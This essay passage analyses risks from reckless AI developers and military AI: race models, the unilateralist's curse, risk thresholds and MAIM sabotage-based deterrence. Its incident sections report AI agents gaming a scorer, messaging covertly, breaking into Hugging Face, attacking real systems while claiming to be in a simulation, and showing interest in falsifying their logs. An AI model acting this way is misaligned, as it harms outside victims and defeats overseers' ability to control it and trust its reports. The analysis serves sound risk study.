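In war, an enemy will also try to deceive the system. Carefully designed inputs can fool current models, and an enemy who knew the dictator's objective would know which inputs to forge. False signs of an imminent attack could make the survival machine strike a third country. A cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to set off a war between great powers, might find it easier to forge such signs than to build a weapon.

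### Taking people out of the decision

A person who checks the machine's conclusions can catch many of these errors, but checking takes time. Paul Scharre, a writer on military AI whom Rodriguez interviewed for the 80,000 Hours podcast, worries that nobody knows how to control escalation or end a war when the fighting happens faster than people can follow.

Rodriguez recalls Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose screen reported in 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have used far more than five. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov compared the warning with what an enemy would plausibly do, which was not part of the computer's task.

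A recent incident has become a popular example of the danger. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, published by The Intercept, Biddle (2026) accuses the technology industry of worrying about imaginary disasters while ignoring a real one. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the facts for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

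*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which made it look reliable. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the evidence and called off the operation.

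The Intercept's headline is stronger than this evidence. CNN relied on four unnamed people, only one of whom said the episode had almost started a war. It could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. China might have answered a boarding with a protest rather than an attack. The chatbot also made a factual error while working for a human analyst, so this was not a case of a badly chosen objective. The episode is better evidence of why checking matters, since a second look prevented the boarding and an army that wants faster decisions will be tempted to skip it.

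Human failures can increase that temptation. In February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that investigators blamed a missed note from an analyst and computer systems that did not share information. The proposed remedy for such gaps is more AI, which may be sensible, since software could have matched the note to the target. But it also gives people more reason to rely on the software.

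### Perimeter and automated retaliation

The best-known attempt to automate a nuclear decision is Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand, which entered service in the mid-1980s. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation. In a crisis they could switch Perimeter on. It would look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, and check whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the high command, the decision to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

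The Dead Hand was meant to retaliate if an enemy had destroyed the Soviet leadership. It used tremors and silence as proxies for that, and the officers were there in case the proxies were wrong. By most accounts, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and the country's leaders rejected it. Rendall and colleagues call the Dead Hand a precedent for automating launch decisions, but as built it is also a precedent for stopping short of full automation. It may have made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real.

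Rendall and colleagues, citing the nuclear strategy scholar James Johnson, suggest that automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. This is plausible because a small country has less time to react, fewer weapons likely to survive a first strike, and perhaps fewer officers whom the ruler trusts to launch them. North Korea's 2022 law on automatic retaliation shows that at least one such government likes the idea, although it is unclear from the law whether a machine or an officer would make the decision.

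General AI would make such a system harder to predict. Perimeter followed a short list of conditions and could do only one thing, whereas a general AI given the broader task of protecting the regime could choose among thousands of actions, some of them long before any explosion. It might also misread people. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume that opponents are rational might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

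### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

Until 2026, the best examples of misspecified objectives came from games and small experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found a clear case of a system pursuing a score at the expense of its purpose.

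OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a piece of software using one specified weakness, and the instructions said no other method would count. But an estimated 30–40% of the tasks were impossible, and many agents given one began looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave each other messages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

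The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents attacked the company Hugging Face and broke in, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. In fact, the scorer made no such check.

Some agents sacrificed their own chances of passing to run experiments for the others, and at least 20% of those studied showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know the attack was happening.

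Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible either until OpenAI told it. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* argues that this kind of uncertainty could start a war. It quotes Stella Biderman, who runs an AI research non-profit, as saying that people would have called the attack cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. If a sanctioned state's system escaped this way, its victims might be even less willing to believe it was an accident.

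The investigation has limits. OpenAI chose the period it covered, and the researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had rewarded cheating by mistake or the agents had learned a goal of their own from correctly specified rewards.

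### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's models also broke into real systems during hacking tests. The company disclosed three cases in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR. In every case the model had been told, wrongly, that it had no internet access.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, after a longer study, it blamed the models too. It found that they misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and took harmful actions to finish their tasks. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used passwords that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.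 When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model usually continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Of the other models, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its surroundings were real, although replays suggest this was lucky. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

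Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated, hidden their actions or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. This is an improvement, but the models said each time that they thought the situation was simulated, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

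Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took actions online that nobody had authorised.

### What less careful builders should expect

A company that studies its models closely can still miss a serious fault. Anthropic's 186-page risk report from August 2026 covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Yet Anthropic acknowledges that its tests before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as the incidents did. It had never run a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within the exercise's scope. It is adding such tests, but thinks other gaps probably remain.

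The models that sanctioned states and armed groups can get are usually weaker than Anthropic's, which for now limits the harm they could do by accident. This protection will fade as open-weight models improve, and a careless builder would have few other safeguards. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar incidents, but a secret programme might not search at all.

Military users would also recreate the conditions in which these incidents happened. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack and safeguards in its released models block many attacks. The companies had switched off such safeguards for the tests. An army's hacking unit would ask for cyberattacks every day and want the safeguards off permanently.

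Better security would help. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have occurred if its partner had properly isolated the tests from the internet. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face attack. A fully isolated military system would also be of little use, since it needs contact with the outside world to defend a border or attack a network.

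### But don't models understand what people mean?

Early writers on this problem often imagined a machine that followed orders literally. Today's language models are much better at inferring intent. If asked to minimise the chance of a coup, a good chatbot will probably advise against starting a war to do it. A model that can infer this needs no separate rule against it, so the cruder mistakes in the dictator's example now look less likely than they did ten years ago.

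Some evidence from 2026 supports this view. Opus 4.7 became much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised an attack. At least one OpenAI agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the attack malicious, according to the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

But it was an exception, as more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task. They understood what OpenAI wanted but did something else. Training can teach a system what its makers mean without making it act accordingly, and a ruler who hands an army over to an AI is counting on it to act on what he means.

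A ruler's intentions may also be muddled. If a dictator wants to be safe, feared and loved but has never decided which matters most, no one can correctly understand what he intends. The system would have to decide which goal comes first, perhaps in the middle of a crisis.

### The danger of perfect obedience

A reckless ruler whose military AI obeyed perfectly might be even more dangerous than one whose AI had a badly specified objective. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse? The AGI alignment tradeoff* that misaligned general AI could cause a catastrophe, but that general AI aligned with its users' aims would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. Many current alignment methods plausibly reduce the risk from misalignment but increase the risk of misuse.

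Whether an AI is more dangerous because it might escape control or because it might obey a catastrophic order depends on its owner. Suppose one system always obeys and has a 2% chance of escaping control. Another has a 10% chance of escaping, but would refuse half of all catastrophic orders. If the ruler has a 20% chance of giving such an order, the obedient system leads to disaster about 22% of the time and the other about 19%. If the ruler has only a 1% chance of giving one, the obedient system leads to disaster about 3% of the time and the other about 10%. Better control therefore makes disaster much less likely under a careful ruler, but under a reckless one it mostly replaces accidental disasters with deliberate ones.

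In principle, developers can escape this trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some methods could make AI safer without making it easier to misuse. A system might be generally reliable but refuse to help with mass killing. Officials have sometimes resisted orders too, as when Albert Speer and others avoided carrying out Hitler's order to destroy Germany's industry. But a regime with an open-weight model can try to train the refusals out of it, and a system that can overrule its owner on moral grounds might also do so when the owner is right.

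Democracies have not agreed on who should set the limits either. The Pentagon has demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful use cases" of their products. Platformer objects that this would permit almost anything, because there are essentially no federal laws on military AI. The Pentagon can fairly reply that nobody elected the companies, but accepting that argument leaves the limits to whoever is giving the orders.

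Bengio warns that governments must deal with misuse and loss of control together, because a remedy for one can worsen the other. He adds that totalitarian regimes are poor at correcting mistakes and might unintentionally let a dangerous AI emerge. Dictators may therefore be among the least able to build the obedient AI they want, and could discover the failure only after giving it control of the army.

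## How much danger does one reckless developer add?

A developer who loses control of a powerful AI endangers people who had no part in building it. The total danger therefore depends on how many developers there are and on how careless the worst of them is. If n developers each have a chance p of causing a disaster, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

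If five developers each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total chance is about 5%. Adding a sixth with a 30% chance raises it to about 33% (1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.7), so stopping that one developer would remove most of the danger. But a hundred fairly careful developers at 1% each give a total of about 63%, and stopping any one of them would hardly help. Torres imagines 500 people who each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that at least one of them presses it within ten years is about 99%.

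The formula exaggerates the danger if developers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a hundred developers all use the same training method, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. Either all of them fail or none does, so the chance of at least one failure is 1% rather than 63%. Real developers' failures are partly correlated, because they read the same research and many of them build on the same open-weight models.

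Developers also differ in what they can build. A group whose AI is far behind the best may lose control of it and do only local damage, which people with stronger systems can contain. If the reckless developer in the first example has only a one in ten chance of building something capable of a global disaster, its 30% risk falls to 3%, and the total risk from all six developers falls from 33% to about 8%. This protection lasts only as long as other people's defences stay ahead of what the group can build.

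### Cutting corners to win

A developer's risk is not fixed, because one with a close rival may take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early and influential model of this. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

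c − s

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the team's hostility to the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The remaining number, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. If µ is small, a weak team can win by dropping its precautions.

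Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, and that e is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 1.2. The follower could match that score only by taking no precautions, but its AI would then certainly cause a disaster, so it gains nothing. The leader wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. If the follower's capability were only 0.6, the leader could raise its safety level to 0.9, and the chance of disaster would fall to 10%.

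Less hostility also reduces the danger. If e is 0.5 and the capabilities are again 1.5 and 1.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The follower could still win by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. But letting the leader win is worth just as much (0.6 × 0.5), so the follower has no reason to cut its safety. The chance of disaster is then 40%.

Both of these teams are rational. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that is reckless by nature, but their scoring rule implies what effect one would have. If the follower takes no precautions whatever the odds, its score is 1.2, and the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay in front. This raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%, even though the reckless team comes second and never builds the AI. But if the reckless team's capability were below 0.5, the leader could take every precaution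 and still win. So a reckless developer can add a great deal of danger when it is close behind the leader, but none when it is far behind.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average danger across all the capabilities that chance might hand out. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cost is the extra risk of disaster, which matters only if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. The gain and the cost balance when s = µ / (e × n), so the chance of disaster is

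1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. With µ at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Two teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **Five teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Nobody can measure µ or e for real developers, so the pattern in these results is more useful than the exact percentages. Greater hostility never makes the race safer, and extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With µ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the danger from 3% to about 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat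 one.

The most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows where it stands, because teams that find they are nearly tied have the strongest reason to drop their precautions.

### What later models change

Later work suggests that this last result depends on how the race works. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that the team with the best score does not always win. If a team's score is d higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

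1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m is how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the chance is 62% if m is 1 and over 99% if m is 10. Countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close cut more corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect is larger only when leads are very decisive. Otherwise, a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability is safer than one in which each country knows only its own.

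They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more. This version of the model describes a reckless group better, because such a group might switch on its own system even after someone else had finished first.

In both of these models, each team chooses its precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can instead speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of that research. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. *Racing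 to Ruin* (2026), another two-firm model, also finds that firms push the technology further when information arrives more slowly. These models fit AI companies better than models with a single choice, so openness probably does more good than harm when rivals have time to respond.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower adds no risk until it takes the lead. Suppose the leader limits itself to half of full speed so that safety research can keep up, and a reckless follower working at full speed starts six months of full-speed work behind. The follower gains half a month every month, so it catches up after a year, and only then may it add a great deal of danger. But this assumes that the follower uses other people's safety research. A cult, or a weapons programme whose engineers are afraid to report problems, might ignore that research and cause a disaster with technology the leader had already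 learned to handle.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a country that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. A very hostile country that is only a little behind gambles on the technology earlier, so the danger comes from it rather than from the leader or a country far behind. In this model too, safety research can backfire by making countries less willing to wait.

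*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental support for this. It found that people playing a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain their behaviour. A game is weak evidence about governments, but this one suggests that ordinary people can become reckless because they are behind in a race.

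### When everyone means well

A developer can cause a disaster without being hostile or ambitious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take a step that affects them all. Each estimates whether the step would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, most will probably see that and hold back, but one who is too optimistic can go ahead alone. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will be badly wrong. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

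"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes 20 countries that could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead. Suppose spraying has a true value of −1, meaning it does more harm than good, and each country's estimate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. A single country then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% if four countries could act and about 97% if 20 could.

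Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, take a vote, or require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of their model, if only one person is able to act, that person should do so when the estimated value is above zero. If two people are able to act, each should do so only when their estimate is above 0.54, and if four are, only when it is above 1.

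A vote on whether to go ahead with something dangerous protects people only from those who take part in it. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York in March 1939 to discuss whether to publish evidence that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two voted against it and he gave way. Szilard had also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France to keep quiet, but they published in March and April. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on nuclear fission.

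Rendall and colleagues think the development of superintelligence may suffer from the same curse. In a 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, while the majority thought it less likely. When opinions differ this much, at least one of the people able to build superintelligence will probably think it safe.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, defends people who act without general consent. Many useful inventions would indeed have come much later if most people had needed to approve them first. That supports tolerating mistakes that people can undo, but it is a weak reason to build a machine that nobody could switch off. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse can also work in the other direction, because when everyone has to agree, as the permanent members of the UN Security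 Council do, a single mistaken pessimist can block something good. A treaty against superintelligence that needed every country's signature would have this problem.

None of their remedies would restrain a leader like Shoko Asahara, who wanted a catastrophe. They could help with well-meaning developers who have misjudged the danger, and there are probably far more of those.

### How much risk is too much?

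Two developers can agree about the danger and still act differently, because one will accept a risk that the other will not. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as an example of caution. Physicists feared that the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire, and J. Robert Oppenheimer asked his superior, Arthur Compton, how much risk was acceptable. Compton answered three in a million. Calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

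This story is doubtful. It comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* also gives three in a million as Compton's condition for continuing. But Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports that Compton calculated the odds at slightly less than one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was never any chance of such a fire. Hendrycks and colleagues also place the scare after Germany's defeat, but it dates from 1942. Three in a million is a sensible standard to discuss, but there is little evidence that anyone used it to decide whether to hold the test.

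Only an extremely reliable calculation can show that a risk is that small. Ord points out that wartime secrecy prevented any outside review. In 1954 scientists at the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times that, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Suppose there was a 1% chance of a comparable mistake in the earlier work and, if there was one, a 1% chance that the danger was real. The risk would have been one in 10,000, about 33 times Compton's limit.

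Even Hitler seems to have disliked the idea of a runaway nuclear reaction. Ord quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who had asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether scientists could keep nuclear fission under control with absolute certainty and got no final answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the thought of the Earth turning into a glowing star under his rule, though he also joked about it. Speer's memoirs are unreliable, and Germany had other reasons for not pursuing the bomb harder. But the story suggests that a ruler can be reckless with millions of lives and still dislike a risk that includes his own country.

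Two heads of AI companies have named much larger risks than Compton did. In a 2023 podcast interview, Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10% to 25%. At a conference in March 2024, Elon Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%. These are forecasts for AI as a whole, and Amodei's included misuse and conflict between countries. Neither said he would accept a risk that large from his own company's work. Someone who thinks others will build dangerous AI anyway can forecast a 20% chance of catastrophe and still believe that joining them reduces it.

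Both figures are also guesses. Bethe could work from measurements of how atomic nuclei behave, but nobody has a comparable theory of when an AI will escape control. The physicist Max Tegmark and three students have proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes. According to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), Tegmark put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. The gap between his figure and Musk's shows how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

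Developers would probably accept too much risk even without rivals, since they would collect much of the profit while everyone shared the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates this effect from those of impatience and competition. Removing a reckless competitor would therefore solve only part of the problem.

### Should a careful developer race to stay ahead?

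If the danger comes mostly from the least careful developer, perhaps a careful developer should hurry to finish first. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States needed a healthy lead over China partly so that it could "cash in" some of that lead to make superintelligence safe. The model in *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports this, because a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions without falling behind.

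Whether hurrying helps depends on how close the reckless developer is. Suppose the first developer to finish decides the outcome, and let q be the chance that it is the reckless one. The chance of disaster is

(1 − q) × a + q × b

where a is the careful developer's own risk and b is the reckless one's. Suppose a is 5%, b is 30% and q is 40%, so that the total is 15%. If the careful developer hurries, q falls to 10% but its own risk rises. If that risk rises to 10%, the total falls to 12% and hurrying was right. If it rises to 15%, the total is 16.5% and hurrying made things worse.

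Suppose the reckless developer is far behind, with a q of only 5%. The total is about 6% if the careful developer takes its time. If the careful developer hurries and its own risk rises to 10%, the total is 10% even if hurrying eliminates the reckless developer's chance. Sanctioned states and armed groups are in this position, so they are a poor reason for the leaders to race. Racing may even help them, since a leader's new models give them something better to steal or copy.

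The argument is stronger against a close rival, but two careful developers may each mistake the other for a reckless one, and then both will hurry. If hurrying raises each one's risk from 5% to 15%, the total danger triples. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a related problem, the "Saviour's Trap", in which a developer that is safer than its rivals has an extra reason to move first.

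Aschenbrenner's plan also requires the leader to slow down once it is ahead. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so, because the Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. They add that China might attack before the United States finished. A company that plans to use its lead to work on safety would face similar pressure from investors and competitors.

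The atomic bomb is the best historical test of the argument, and in that case the reckless rival, Germany, turned out to be far behind. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat at first decided to tell nobody that a chain reaction might be possible. He changed his mind when war broke out, because he feared a German bomb, and later joined the Manhattan Project. He left in late 1944 after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. The project continued, and tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

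## Can irrational actors be deterred from building general AI?

Racing is a poor response to a reckless developer who is far behind. Other countries could instead threaten that developer or keep it from getting the chips and models it needs. Threats work only on people who have something to lose and who take the threat into account, while withholding chips works on anyone as long as their project needs a lot of them.

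### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage to deter any state from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* describes an earlier version of the idea from 2023, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI and wrote that participating countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

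MAIM is a series of escalating steps. A state starts by spying on its rival's project. If the project looks dangerous, the state can secretly corrupt the training of a model, then openly attack the data centres' computers, then fire missiles at the buildings. The last step is to threaten things unrelated to AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to stop. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds more extreme steps, such as assassinating leading researchers or exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to wreck its electronics.

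Supporters of MAIM think that the United States and China are already in this position. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company needs to stay competitive.

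MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power holds back because the other could destroy it in return. But MAIM relies on stopping a project early, which Hendrycks and Khoja compare to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. It doesn't require the saboteur to have weapons that can survive a first strike, or the victim to know who the saboteur was.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang attach the condition that destabilising AI must be "restricted to rational actors". Two governments that deter each other gain little if a third party who ignores threats can build the same AI. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a defence of MAIM on the online forum LessWrong, accepts that non-state actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence" and proposes keeping large amounts of computing power away from them. So even MAIM's supporters don't offer it as a way to deter a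 cult. They also want to keep that computing power from "rogue states", although such states have far more to lose than a cult.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

*Refining MAIM* lists seven conditions a threat must meet to deter anyone. Only one is about rationality, and it requires only that the target take some account of costs and benefits. A government that dislikes risk may even be easier to deter than one that maximizes expected value, because a high chance of losing a huge investment could put it off a project that was worth trying on average. But fear of a rival's superintelligence could make a normally cautious government gamble.

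The answers differ a good deal between a superpower, a sanctioned state and a cult like Aum Shinrikyo:

| Condition | Superpower | Sanctioned state | Apocalyptic cult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It must cross the red line to do the forbidden thing** | Doubtful | Yes if it builds, no if it downloads | No |
| **Others can see it cross** | Partly | Only at large sites | Rarely |
| **Others can tell it where the line is** | Partly | Yes | Not if nobody has noticed it |
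| **Others are able to carry out the threat** | They can cause delay | Yes, at large sites | Yes, if police find it |
| **Others are willing to** | Doubtful | More against Iran than North Korea | Yes |
| **The threat outweighs the gain** | Doubtful | Usually | Not for those who welcome death |
| **It responds to costs and benefits** | Yes | Probably | In part |

The superpower is the most likely of the three to weigh costs sensibly, but it is hard to deter through MAIM in almost every other respect. Irrationality is the main obstacle only with the cult, which is also hard to deter for other reasons.

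### Deterring a superpower

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no people involved. It is hard to say when a developer crosses that line, because a company could hand over a little more of the work each month without any single change seeming to justify a war. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, although people still direct the work. *Refining MAIM* adds that the line comes very late, since a country that waits for fully automated research may have little time left to respond. It proposes drawing the line instead at making advanced chips or gathering them in huge data centres, because outsiders can watch both.

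Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that threats can work without specifying exactly what would trigger them. For example, American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "devastating", and nobody has shut down the American power grid. But rivals might have left the grid alone for other reasons. Everyone would also recognise a national blackout, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI laboratory had automated its research.

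Spies may also misjudge how close a rival is to building general AI. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* lists the difficulty of observing thresholds among the most obvious limits of the comparison with nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Spies can also overestimate a rival's progress. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, the Americans might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

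Such false alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose one in 100 large data centre projects is a secret bid for superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of the bids but wrongly suspect 5% of the ordinary projects. Out of 10,000 projects, they would correctly suspect 90 and wrongly suspect 495. If a government bombed every project they suspected, about 85% of its targets would be ordinary projects.

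Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept them. *Refining MAIM* objects that this is circular. A state would need inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but it would get them only if the threat had already worked. The state could instead threaten something easier to find, such as a port or a power station, but that would look like blackmail.

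Even a well-aimed attack might only cause delay. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to an earlier one if somebody corrupts the latest. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that *Refining MAIM* describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed the projects but didn't stop them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

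The threat of a delay may be too weak to deter a government from building superintelligence. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 to a government that has a 50% chance of building it first, and that sabotage would do the government 10 units of harm on the same scale. If sabotage also cuts the chance to 40%, the project is still worth 40 − 10, or 30, so the government continues. To make it stop, sabotage would have to cut the chance below 10%.

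Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Defending data centres takes resources away from research, and the rival may choose safer methods if the riskiest ones are the most likely to be sabotaged. A country that ignores every warning also reveals its intentions. These are good reasons to expect sabotage to slow a race, but a slower race is safer only if somebody uses the extra time for safety research or negotiation.

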